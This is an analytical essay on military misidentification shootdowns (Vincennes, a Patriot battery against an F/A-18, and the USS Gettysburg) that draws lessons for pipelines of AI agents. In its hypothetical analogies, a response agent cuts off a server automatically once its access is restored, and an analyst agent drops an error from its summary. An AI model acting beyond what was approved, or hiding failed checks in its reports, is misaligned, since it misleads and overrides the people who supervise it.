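The crew's recent experience also wrongly suggested that the aircraft was military. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But crews mostly challenged aircraft that already looked military, so these figures are a poor guide to what a new track was likely to be. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day.

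The large screen made the airliner look even stranger because it showed the 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line, drawn slightly off the true center. The airliner was a little over three miles from the center, well inside the corridor. Rogers had seen other airliners fly along the center line, so he counted the difference as a reason for suspicion.

### One number, two aircraft

US and allied warships shared radar tracks over a data network called Link 11, and each ship had its own block of track numbers. The Vincennes first assigned the airliner the number 4474. The USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, also tracked it and entered it on the network as 4131. Aegis correctly matched both tracks to the same aircraft and kept the number 4131 without alerting anyone. The number 4474 then became available for reuse.

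*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway's 1992 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, reconstructs, with Rogers's help, what happened to the old number. Outside the Gulf, the destroyer USS Spruance happened to assign 4474 to a descending US Navy A-6 attack jet. A British warship, HMS Manchester, then joined the network and brought the Spruance's track with it. By this account, the jet appeared in the Vincennes's data as 4474 just as the airliner came within 20 miles.

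Rogers still knew the airliner by its old number and asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number and answered that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. If the operator had selected the airliner's symbol on the screen, the computer would have displayed the right aircraft. Cox accepts this explanation and describes the answer as "true, but for the wrong aircraft".

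The tapes support part of the story. At 10:22, an operator at a fire control console selected track 4474 for five seconds. That number then belonged to an aircraft flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, 110 miles from the ship and in a different direction from the airliner. The same console had followed the airliner as 4474 a few minutes earlier, so a mix-up is easy to understand. The display also showed distance, so the operator could have noticed that this aircraft was 110 miles away instead of 20. If he answered Rogers with only the altitude and speed, he left out the distance, which would have exposed the mistake.

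A pipeline of AI agents can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a help desk merges two duplicate tickets and later gives the discarded number to a new case. An agent that still has the old number will receive an accurate answer about the wrong customer, and nothing in the answer will look like an error. The Vincennes crew needed to know that the track number had changed. Checking whether the two tracks belonged together would not have helped, because the merger was correct.

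### Spoken reports of a descent

Fogarty found that Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then, in the last 20 or 30 seconds before the order to fire, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending, though his own display would have shown it climbing.

The large screens could not show altitude. Rogers had a smaller display that could, but he was using his equipment to follow the gunboats, and he generally relied on operators who were better trained to read the figures. His air warfare adviser sat beside him with a display that would have shown the climb at a glance. The adviser passed on the report without checking that display, and later said of the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them".

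The voice circuits made it harder to notice a mistake. Heavy use degraded their sound quality, and the crew had to switch back and forth between two circuits. One operator reported that "the contact" was descending but gave no track number, so listeners had to work out which aircraft he meant. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's report of a descent, but Crowe could not tell whether they had each seen evidence of it or had heard it from one another.

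Radio operators in the same room were reading out the correct altitudes in their warnings to the aircraft: 4,000 feet at 10:19, 7,000 at 10:21, then 9,000 and 10,000 at 10:22. But each warning contained only one altitude, so a listener would have had to remember the previous one to notice the climb. The coordinator stated the trend directly in his report, but got it wrong.

Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much this report mattered. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal" and issued the adviser a letter of censure for failing to check it. Crowe doubted that it would have settled the matter, since the aircraft was still approaching without answering and could have attacked from its true altitude. The Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn. Fogarty seems closer to Crist, since he concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

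The errors then passed up the chain of command. After the shootdown, the Vincennes reported that its target had been descending at 7,800 feet and 445 knots. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the plane had been diving, at an altitude of 7,000 to 9,000 feet and a speed of more than 500 miles per hour. Since 445 knots is 512 miles per hour, his figures probably came from the ship's report.

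### Why the crew reported a descent

Fogarty's main explanation is "scenario fulfillment", which means unconsciously fitting new information to a story one already expects. Once the coordinator was convinced that the aircraft was an attacking F-14, he would have expected it to dive. Navy medical specialists advised Fogarty on this, and his report also cites stress and fixation on a task as possible influences. (The Navy went on to study how stress affects such decisions.)

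The theory explains why a person might report the opposite of what his screen showed, but it is hard to test because almost any mistake that made the aircraft seem more dangerous would support it. The medical evidence is also less clear than the report suggests. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) quotes a passage from the medical team's report that Rogers published in his memoir. In that passage, the team called it "highly implausible" that five or more crew members would misperceive the data in the same way. Rogers had an obvious interest in publishing the passage, but it raises doubts about how firmly the specialists supported the official explanation. Five psychologists later told Congress that stress had contributed to the shootdown, but they based their view on the official reports and had not examined the crew.

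Dotterway argues instead that eight crew members were seeing data from the A-6. Her best evidence is that two operators remembered the target flying at 445 and 450 knots, very close to the 448 recorded for the A-6 and well above anything the airliner reached. But people can misremember speeds without having seen another aircraft's data. A crew member on the Sides recalled 480 knots at about 10:18, when the airliner was flying at 232.

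Her statistics are weaker than they look. She plotted 18 remembered altitudes against time and found only a loose downward trend, with a correlation of −0.49. She then removed nine, seven because they roughly matched the airliner's real altitude and two because they seemed out of place. The correlation among the rest was −0.84, which she took as evidence of a second, descending aircraft. But removing the memories that match a climb naturally makes the rest look more like a descent.

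The timing is also a problem for the swapped-number explanation. Aegis dropped the new track 4474 about 40 seconds after the five-second lookup, so it was gone before 10:24. Six of the nine altitudes that Dotterway kept date from 10:24. The published timeline lists no other lookup of the reused number, although it has deletions and doesn't cover the captain's console or those of the two officers beside him. One operator may well have read the A-6's altitude aloud, and others may have repeated it, but eight people probably weren't watching the A-6 on their screens. In a later article with Roberts, *The Vincennes incident*, Dotterway was more cautious and called the swapped numbers "one possible explanation".

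Fogarty suggested two simpler sources of error. One is that the 7,800 feet the air control supervisor remembered was the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. This might also explain why three other operators remembered 7,700 or 7,800 feet.

The other explanation is that somebody confused distance with altitude. The coordinator was calling out the range at every opportunity, and a listener could have taken "12, 11, 10" to mean thousands of feet. Crist says that the coordinator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate this confusion would produce. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was ten miles away. This evidence is only circumstantial, but the confusion accounts for the reported rate of descent better than the A-6 does.

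These explanations are compatible. An operator could have read out the A-6's descent at 10:22, the coordinator could have mixed up distance and altitude at 10:23, and a crew expecting an attack would have had little reason to question either. The tapes show that the ship's computer reused the number and that somebody looked it up, but they cannot show whether Rogers heard the result. That part depends on his own account.

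### Gaps in the official account

Fogarty concluded that no track-number "crossover" had occurred, because the network never assigned 4131 to two aircraft at once. That finding does not address the possible confusion over 4474, which referred to two different aircraft at different times. According to Roberts, Rogers says the crew briefed investigators on this. Roberts found that Fogarty's report never fully took it into account. As a result, the report's recommendations do not mention reused track numbers.

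The report also said that Aegis had worked as designed. Time covered the leaked findings under the headline *Blaming Men Not Machines*. But Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the manual IFF unit follow the selected aircraft, and giving crews the option to display altitude on the large screens. These recommendations suggest that he thought the design had made the crew's mistakes easier to make.

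Evans made the harshest criticism in a 1993 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. He pointed out that the public version of the report omitted that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters. It emphasized the crew's lack of time but did not cover whether Rogers had created that pressure by racing toward the gunboats for half an hour. Fogarty also gave no opinion on whether the operators were telling the truth. At least four people testified that the airliner had taken off toward the northeast, when it had gone southwest, and Fogarty did not resolve the contradiction. David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, had judged the aircraft harmless but did not tell Rogers. He said that investigators never addressed his view that the available information could have prevented the shootdown.

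Evans doubted the track-number explanation as well, because Rogers had announced his intention to fire before the A-6 could have appeared as 4474. The jet therefore could not have caused that first decision. But Rogers let the airliner pass the 20-mile mark without firing because he had detected no radar emissions from it, and a report of a descent could still have influenced his final decision two minutes later. Evans also noticed that the second aircraft was 180 miles away in Rogers's memoir but 110 miles away on the tapes. This could be a simple error, or Rogers may have been describing a different aircraft.

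The flight records of the USS Forrestal, the A-6's carrier, might help settle this, but journalists cited by Roberts say investigators never interviewed the commanders aboard. Evans called on the Navy to declassify the full tracking files, which could show whether the A-6 was where Dotterway places it. They would not show what the operator told Rogers after looking up 4474.

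## How a hold on firing turned into an order to fire: the US Navy F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown on March 23, commanders required someone to take an extra step before any Patriot could launch. Ten days later, an officer took that step to get the launchers ready, apparently without meaning to fire. Two missiles launched automatically and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

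The evidence is much thinner than for the Vincennes. CENTCOM took more than 20 months to release its findings, and released only a short summary. Hawley's account comes from his later work with the Army. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, relied on unnamed Army sources, although as a CBS-11 reporter he had traveled with the battalion involved. He found that none of the battalion's data recorders were working that night, so investigators could not replay what the screens had displayed.

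### A second look before firing

The Tornado shootdown and a second incident both contributed to the change. Within two days of the shootdown, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto him, and knocked the radar out. The battery's crew had reportedly taken cover from artillery and left the system in automatic mode (UPI, 2003).

Patriot crews could choose a different mode for each kind of threat. Scharre (2018) explains in *Army of None* that the Army now ordered them to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles, which is how the computer had classified the Tornado. The Army kept automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which allow very little time to react. Crews also put their launchers on standby, so a battery could track targets but could not fire until someone made the launchers ready again. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second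 look" before an engagement.

| Label on the track | Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers made ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missile | Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires only if a person authorizes it |
| Ballistic missile | Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless a person stops it |

Firing on a supposed anti-radiation missile therefore took two human actions, but firing on a supposed ballistic missile took only one, which sounded like a preparatory step. The change was a good response to the error that had killed the Tornado's crew. UPI reported that a British commander trusted the revised rules enough to tell his aircrews that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement".

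Patriot had other ways to hold fire besides standby. UPI, citing Army documents, lists an "engage hold" command that blocked automatic launches against a particular target. With that command, a crew could have made the launchers ready and still decided for itself whether to fire at that target. But someone would have had to apply the command to each suspicious track in time, whereas standby covered every track at once.

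### From preparation to launch

Shortly after midnight on April 2, White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back to their aircraft carrier. One Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the battalion's command center, which designated the jet's flight path as a missile track, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also reported a missile. Its crew concluded the missile was heading for them and the troops they were protecting.

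Riggs identifies this second unit as Echo Battery and says its screens showed the missile's predicted impact point at the battery's position. Before the war, intelligence briefings had told the battalion to expect missiles with chemical warheads in that area.

The battalion's tactical director then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." For an automatic launch against a ballistic missile, the computer needed three things:

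- automatic mode for ballistic missiles
- a track labeled as a threatening ballistic missile
- a launcher in ready status

The first two were already in place, and the order supplied the third. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot under pressure.

The crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. Riggs's sources say the interceptors launched before anybody could check. Commanders had introduced standby to give people time for such a check, but the crew was most likely to check while getting ready to fire, when the hold was already off.

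News reports of the CENTCOM summary differ on what the director ordered. The Washington Post wrote that the center ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary as saying that the center "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", and reports that two missiles followed. This wording fits Hawley's account better. The summary also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, without saying which ones. Somebody may have skipped another check, in which case the safeguard's design was only part of the problem.

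### A missile that was not there

The summary did not explain why two batteries detected a missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Scharre thinks another Patriot radar nearby was the likely source, because the batteries were strung out along the highway to Baghdad instead of spread over a wide area, so their beams may have overlapped.

In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the MIT professor Theodore Postol, a longtime critic of Patriot, describes how this could happen. A radar measures distance by how long its pulse takes to return. If two similar radars are tracking the same jet, the first can pick up the second's pulse bouncing off it. When that echo arrives slightly after its own, the first radar registers another object farther away. A delay of a tenth of a millisecond would put this "ghost" about nine miles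 behind the jet. For certain altitudes and distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

Postol was guessing, as his title says. His calculation shows that a jet could produce such a track, but not that White's did. Still, his explanation would resolve an apparent conflict between the sources. CENTCOM said crews misidentified White's jet, while Hawley and Scharre say the missile track was false and the jet was a separate object. If the false track was an echo from the jet, both descriptions are partly right.

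Scharre says White's transponder was answering IFF queries and Patriot's radar displayed his jet as an aircraft. This did not protect him, because the computer was firing at the other track. A May 2003 news report, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan Dennis White* (2004), says Patriot did not look for an IFF reply from anything it had labeled a missile. The query in the Tornado case suggests this was not true of every missile label. But even if the computer had sent a query, it might not have linked White's reply to a track several miles away.

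The interceptors were PAC-3s, a newer type that destroys its target by hitting it directly. Each steers toward the point where the ground radar predicts the target will be, then uses its own seeker for the final approach. There was no missile at that point, and the seekers locked onto the F/A-18 instead. The seekers were the first sensors to get close to the supposed target, so in principle they could have exposed the error. But they were built to find something to hit, and apparently nothing in their design made them break off when that object was a jet.

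Hawley describes White as "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time", but if Postol is right, White's position may have been less of a coincidence. A ghost lies in the same direction from the radar as the aircraft that causes it, so an interceptor flying toward the ghost could easily pass near the aircraft.

According to Riggs, the screens then showed the missile as destroyed, and the crews celebrated. Hawley doubts they knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. Checking whether the shot had worked, the final step of the engagement, therefore gave the crews another reason to believe the missile had been real.

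### Three reports, perhaps one error

According to the summary quoted in The Washington Post, operators at both batteries and the command center became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile" as the reports came in. Their confidence would have been reasonable if the three groups had reached this conclusion separately.

But the command center had no radar, so its missile track only repeated what the first battery had reported. The second battery had its own radar, but it was the same kind and was probably prone to the same false tracks. If interference between Patriot radars was the cause, adding a battery could even have produced another false report. The first crew may also have influenced the second, because the battalion's computer passed labels between batteries. The public summary does not say whether the second battery classified the track before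 or after it received the first battery's label. The three reports therefore came from at most two observations, possibly with a single cause, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

The battalion had good reason to be suspicious of missile tracks. Scharre calls the interference "novel and unexpected" and writes that the operators could not have known there was no missile. That is probably fair for this track in the seconds available, but Riggs had watched the same battalion struggle with false missiles for weeks before the invasion. Once, a missile symbol appeared on the screens in Kuwait, and an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told Riggs's crew that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. An officer was sending daily reports of the problem to higher command, and Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false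 tracks for practice.

Riggs's sources say that the April 2 track resembled none of the earlier false ones and that its symbol showed several batteries tracking it. Agreement between batteries may therefore have reassured people who had learned to distrust a single radar. A better check would have used a source outside Patriot, such as the air controllers handling White's flight.

### The dispute over the reprimand

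An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the engagement. The board decided there had been enough evidence to stop the missiles after launch. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias, in which people who know how an event ended overestimate how clear the signs were beforehand. In his view, the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, under commanders who encouraged them to trust the system.

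Some evidence supports the board. About 100 miles to the south, the computer at Alpha Battery also labeled the other F/A-18 a ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, according to Riggs, but its officers waited to examine the flight data, and the second pilot survived. UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) also briefly reports that Patriots nearly shot down another F-18, although it may be referring to the earlier scare in Kuwait. If Riggs is right, the data were good enough to raise doubts in a crew that looked at them.

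But Alpha was farther back and had more time. UPI reported that White died six seconds after radioing that he had seen two launches, while his father said in interviews that it was less than ten seconds. In that time, the tactical director would have had to notice an unintended launch, question a track that two batteries had reported, look up its speed and order the interceptors destroyed. If the track had been a real missile, destroying them might have let it hit the troops below.

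Hawley is more convincing on the failure to abort. The board's case would have been stronger if it had focused on the order to make the launchers ready, since a tactical director should know which mode the batteries are in. Even then, much of the responsibility would lie with the people who designed a hold that a routine preparation could cancel.

Apparently no one acted on the board's recommendation of a reprimand. When CENTCOM released its summary, a spokeswoman said "no disciplinary action was warranted", and Scharre writes that nobody was found at fault in either Patriot shootdown. Hawley does not say what happened to the recommendation.

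### One command, two meanings

The director saw making the launchers ready as a way to prepare for a decision, but automatic mode had already made that decision, and launcher readiness was the last condition for carrying it out. Standby had stopped the battery from firing without cancelling its instruction to fire at ballistic missiles, so the battery would launch by default once it was able to fire again.

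A similar hold can work if everybody understands what releasing it does. Aegis ships have a key that cuts off power to the weapons, even when the computer is in its most automatic setting. Scharre watched a crew use it in a simulation at the Navy's Aegis training center. When the tactical action officer turned the key to restore power, the computer fired within a few seconds, just as Patriot did when its launchers became ready. But the Aegis crew treated turning the key as the decision to fire, and the officer turned it back as soon as the missile launched. Because the simulation was staged for a visitor, it is better evidence of how the Navy trains than of how crews behave under attack.

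The same fault could easily occur among the network-guarding agents from the first section. Suppose the response agent wrongly cuts off the company's order server, and managers remove its access to the network controls but leave it in automatic mode. A week later, the analyst agent reports another theft, and an administrator restores the response agent's access so that it will be ready if needed. The response agent immediately cuts off the server. The administrator approved only the access, but in automatic mode the agent acts on any report of theft. Restoring access would have been harmless if the managers had also set the agent to ask for approval before acting.

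After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, reversed the default by barring crews from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. The Defense Science Board preferred to give operators more control over the system's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. The Air Force's rule could take effect immediately, but it left troops with little protection if Iraq fired again. Patriot crews had no more ballistic missiles to engage in that war, so the rule was never tested against one.

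## How unreported faults mislead later stages: USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On the night of December 21, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Gettysburg's IFF faults were on the ship itself, unlike the fault in the Tornado case, which was in the aircraft, where the Patriot crew could not have known about it. Several of the ship's sailors knew that the equipment often failed, but those on duty that night did not know it was failing then.

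The Navy released its 152-page investigation on December 4, 2025. It redacted more of this report than of the three others it published that day, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG deployment* (2025). In a one-paragraph summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blames poor cohesion, too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", its term for stepping in when a colleague is making a mistake. The summary leaves out the equipment faults, which make up much of what reporters have quoted from the full report.

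### Two launches and an abort

The first jet was a tanker that had been refueling other fighters. Its crew saw a missile rise from the Gettysburg and assumed the ship was firing at a Houthi drone. Then the missile turned toward them, and they ejected just before it hit, at about 11:25 p.m. Greenwich Mean Time (2:25 a.m. in Yemen).

The ship fired at a second Super Hornet 92 seconds later, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable accidents* (2025). This jet had refueled from the first one shortly before. Its pilot accelerated and kept a hand on the ejection handle, then saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed about 100 feet away, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The crew was preparing to fire on a third friendly aircraft when someone on the ship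 yelled "abort".

### A cruiser that rarely sailed with its carrier

The Gettysburg directed air defense for the Truman's strike group, the carrier and its escorts. But it had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It had rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea on December 18, three days before it fired. The group had planned ten days of training together at sea before the deployment but got two, because the Navy was short of refueling ships on the East Coast. Air Force Times reported that a strike group official told investigators the group had to work down a list of exercises and never had time to repeat one that went badly.

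The Gettysburg also did not help plan that night's strikes on Yemen. The carrier's air wing prepared a briefing on air defense, but it did not reach every ship, and the strike group's air defense commander had not fully approved it. Investigators found that people across the cruiser's control room "did not understand the timing of the event", the jets' departure and return routes, or how the Houthis might respond.

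The Houthis then struck back sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships against drones and missiles. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, later said the change had "surprised" him, and he called his superiors to object. When the jets eventually headed back to the carrier, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and sailors on the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed, when at least three were still in the air.

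The Vincennes crew had a similar problem with the airline schedule. In both cases, someone had written down information that would have explained the aircraft, but the people watching the screen could not use it in time. The Gettysburg's crew was arguably worse off, because it had ruled out the correct answer, based on a mistaken belief, before anyone looked at the track.

### What the control room had to work with

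Normally the crew would not have depended on the plan, since an Aegis cruiser has several ways to recognize a friendly jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' technical findings most fully. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* adds more detail. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote it in early 2025, while the investigation was still under way. He relied on unnamed sources, but the investigators' report later supported several of his claims.

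| Source | What it normally provides | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A coded reply from a friendly aircraft | Several intermittent faults |
| Link 16 data network | Each jet's own report of its identity and position | Down for about three hours that evening; faulty position reports |
| The ship's SPY-1 radar | Tracks of nearby aircraft and missiles | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed |
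| E-2D Hawkeye radar plane | A view from above | Radar trouble |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) | One track built from the radars of several ships and aircraft | Out of service, according to Eyer |

Sailors said the IFF equipment kept old replies on the display, sometimes failed to show replies in Mode 5 (the encrypted successor to Mode 4), and at other times failed to match replies to the tracks from CEC. A missing reply makes a friendly jet look unidentified, but an old reply can also lead a crew to mistake an unknown aircraft for a friendly one. The crew therefore could not have solved the problem just by giving less weight to missing replies.

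The faults also came and went. Intermittent faults are harder to catch than a complete breakdown because an operator who tests the equipment while it is working will conclude that nothing is wrong.

Link 16 was out from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. on the investigators' timeline, so it had been running again for more than two hours when the ship fired. That may have falsely reassured the crew, because one jet's position reports can fail to reach one ship's screens even when the network is up. Investigators listed a problem with these reports among the cruiser's deficiencies. They concluded that "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working had contributed to the shootdown.

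According to Eyer, the jet was reportedly not transmitting on Link 16 at the time. He also writes that position reports were getting stuck in the ship's software. The first fault was in the aircraft and the second was on the ship, but in either case the operators would have seen nothing.

The helicopter landing may have caused the crew to lose a correct identification of the jet that the ship later shot down. A cruiser shuts down much of its radar while a helicopter lands, to avoid harming the helicopter. According to Eyer, at least one operator had already received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet. The crew then reduced the radar coverage, and when the radar detected the jet again, someone labeled it "vampire", the Navy's term for an incoming anti-ship missile. If this is right, the correct identification was probably lost along with the track, whereas on the Vincennes information from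 other aircraft had become attached to the airliner.

### Faults that nobody passed on

A broken sensor is less dangerous when its users know it is broken. On the Gettysburg, that knowledge existed in several places but did not reach the people identifying aircraft.

The most direct failure happened at the change of shift. New operators took over in the control room while the jets were returning, and they did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning, The Washington Times (2025) reported. They could see the tracks that the previous shift had been watching, but the tracks came with no warning about the equipment behind them. (Not everyone in the room was fresh. Some sailors had been on duty for more than nine hours.)

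Warnings also did not move up the chain of command. Early in the deployment, which began in September, the Navy identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's core system for working with other units, according to Business Insider. The problems affected identification, tracking and weapons coordination. Yet the strike group did essentially nothing about the repeated IFF failures. Eyer adds that the crew knew CEC was out of service and did not report it.

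Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame when he signed the investigation. "I failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated", he wrote, referring to both the equipment and the group's lack of practice. A commander who hears that either IFF or Link 16 is unreliable may reasonably expect the other to make up for it, and needs both reports to see the danger.

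Eyer describes a third gap, between the Navy's engineers and the ship's crew. The Navy delivers ship software on a schedule, and every version contains known faults. Engineers decide which ones they must fix before delivery and do not tell crews about the rest. Eyer considers this acceptable most of the time, because the remaining faults are usually trivial and a crew could do little about them. But he says the Navy rushed the Gettysburg's version, and that it contained serious faults the crew didn't know about.

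This last claim is the weakest of the three, because it rests on Eyer's unnamed sources. Investigators documented the failures at the shift change and in the chain of command. Those failures would also have been easier to prevent, since it would have taken only a line in the handover notes to warn the new operators not to trust a missing reply.

The same thing can happen among the network-guarding agents. Suppose the analyst agent queries the company's backup system to see whether a scheduled job explains a large transfer, but the system is down. If the query returns an empty list, the analyst agent will write that no scheduled job matches, and the response agent will treat this as evidence of theft. If the query returns an error and the analyst agent includes it in its conclusion, the response agent can tell that the check failed. But the analyst agent could easily drop the error when it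 summarizes its findings.

### From "unknown" to "cruise missile"

The returning Super Hornets appeared on the Gettysburg's screens as "unknown". That label was accurate, but it covered different situations, including an aircraft that had not answered a query and one whose reply the ship's equipment had lost. An operator who believed the equipment worked would naturally assume the aircraft had not answered.

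The label was also dangerous because of the firing rule. Eyer writes that with the group under attack, ships had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly", which resembles Patriot's "weapons free" status. Under such a rule, losing a friendly aircraft's reply has the same effect as labeling it hostile. There is a case for the rule, because a ship has very little time to respond to a cruise missile, but it assumes that friendly aircraft can reliably identify themselves.

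The crew still had to decide what the unknown tracks were, and the circumstances suggested they were missiles. The group had been fighting off drones and cruise missiles within the previous hour, according to Eyer, and there was some confusion on the cruiser about whether the attack had ended. A jet coming in to land also flies toward the ships and descends, as an attacking missile might. It is unclear from the public account how much the flight path influenced the crew.

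The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed probably mattered most. Under Bayes' rule, if a crew assigns zero probability to a friendly jet being in the air, no amount of evidence can raise it. Real people are less rigid, and a clear Mode 5 reply might have changed the crew's minds, but the ship was losing those replies.

The crew also had reason to think that several systems agreed. Suppose a track is equally likely to be a missile or a returning jet, and the crew believes that IFF and Link 16 each miss one friendly aircraft in ten, independently of each other. As in the Tornado example, each silence then multiplies the odds of a missile by ten:

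1 × 10 × 10 = 100 to 1, or about 99%

Now suppose that the ship is actually losing half of all friendly replies, and that a single software fault blocks both kinds of message at once. The first silence then only doubles the odds, and the second adds nothing:

1 × 2 × 1 = 2 to 1, or about 67%

The crew would be nearly certain the track was hostile when there was still one chance in three that it was friendly. These numbers are invented, but the shared fault may have been real. Eyer writes that IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic warfare messages were all getting stuck in Aegis's command and decision software. He says an operator had recognized the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but that electronic warfare message got stuck too. If so, a fault in one program blocked three methods of identification that the crew would have thought of as separate.

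Eyer describes Aegis's final safeguard as an automatic IFF query before any launch. A valid Mode 5 reply prevents the ship from firing. Like Patriot's last query, this check has the same weakness as the earlier ones, and it can fail without anything looking wrong on the launch console.

CEC could have offered a more independent view. Eyer argues that a working CEC would have removed any chance of firing on a friendly aircraft. This seems too strong, because one of the IFF faults sailors reported was a failure to match replies with CEC tracks. Even with CEC working, the crew might have had an aircraft's accurate position but not its identity.

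Eyer also calls the shootdown "inevitable" given the software faults, but he writes elsewhere in the article that the ship might have avoided it by following its own procedures. The second view fits better with the investigators' finding that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the aircraft were friendly. At 11:25 p.m., the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what the group had been tracking as a cruise missile, so the correct identification was on at least one display at about the time of the first launch.

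### The finding against the captain

Investigators concluded that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his control room team could not help him regain it. They judged his decision to fire wrong given all the information available to him. They cited the poor condition of the ship's IFF, its Link 16 position reports and what is presumably CEC, and the poor proficiency of sailors on the ship and across the group. They found that Hodges could have understood and reduced both problems.

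News outlets quote one word of the conclusion differently. TWZ quotes it as calling the decision "neither responsible nor prudent", while Breaking Defense, The Aviationist, The Washington Times and Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* all have "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose quotes enough of the sentence to show that it is the same one, so "reasonable" is almost certainly correct and "responsible" a copying error. Calling the decision unreasonable means that the available information did not justify it, whereas calling it irresponsible suggests that the captain neglected his duty.

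The Aviationist also writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. This is hard to reconcile with the finding or with the malfunctions the same article describes. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that the equipment deficiencies meant the ship was not tracking aircraft properly and might misidentify them.

How fair the finding is depends on what Hodges knew about the faults. If the IFF problems were as frequent as his sailors said, he should have known about them, and he could have required operators to announce the system's status at each shift change. He also knew that commanders had reassigned jets that night, so he had reason to doubt that everyone had landed on schedule. But he did not cut the group's training short, and investigators acknowledged that earlier decisions beyond his control had limited his options. They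 also found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to speak up forcefully, and nobody on the carrier ordered a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

The case against Hodges therefore looks stronger for the weeks before the shootdown than for the seconds before the first launch. It is difficult to say more because the redactions leave the public unsure exactly what his display showed or what his team told him. He left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times reported that the Navy had "relieved" him, a word that can mean a dismissal or a routine change of command. The Washington Times described the change as the end of a standard two-year tour, and Eyer wrote that the Navy had not fired him.

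### A fault across the fleet

TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser Was In The Middle Of A Refueling Mission* reports that the Gettysburg was the first ship of its class to complete a major modernization, which included upgrades to its air defense systems. After the shootdown, the Navy found that the problem in how Aegis worked with IFF went well beyond this ship. When the investigation came out, a Navy officer told reporters that the problem was "across the board".

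Another officer said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis deficiencies. That is slightly less than the cost of one Super Hornet, roughly $60 million. The figure covers Aegis problems in general, and the officers did not say how much went to IFF. The Navy had not finished the work by December 2025, when one officer described it as still "on a path" to clearing the backlog of software faults.

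More than 30 US warships had taken part in the fighting around the Red Sea. If most of them had the same IFF problem, it rarely led to a shootdown by itself, and the Gettysburg's lack of practice with its carrier, reduced radar coverage and shift change probably explain why it did there. This comparison is limited because the officers did not say how badly the fault affected each ship, and crews may have had close calls that never became public.

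In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea also misidentified a friendly aircraft and fired at an American Reaper drone. The missiles failed to reach the drone only because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to Business Insider.

The Navy has also introduced 15 training initiatives for surface crews. In the remarks TWZ published, the officers did not say whether crews now receive a list of known faults with each new software version.

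## Why operators accept the machine's answer

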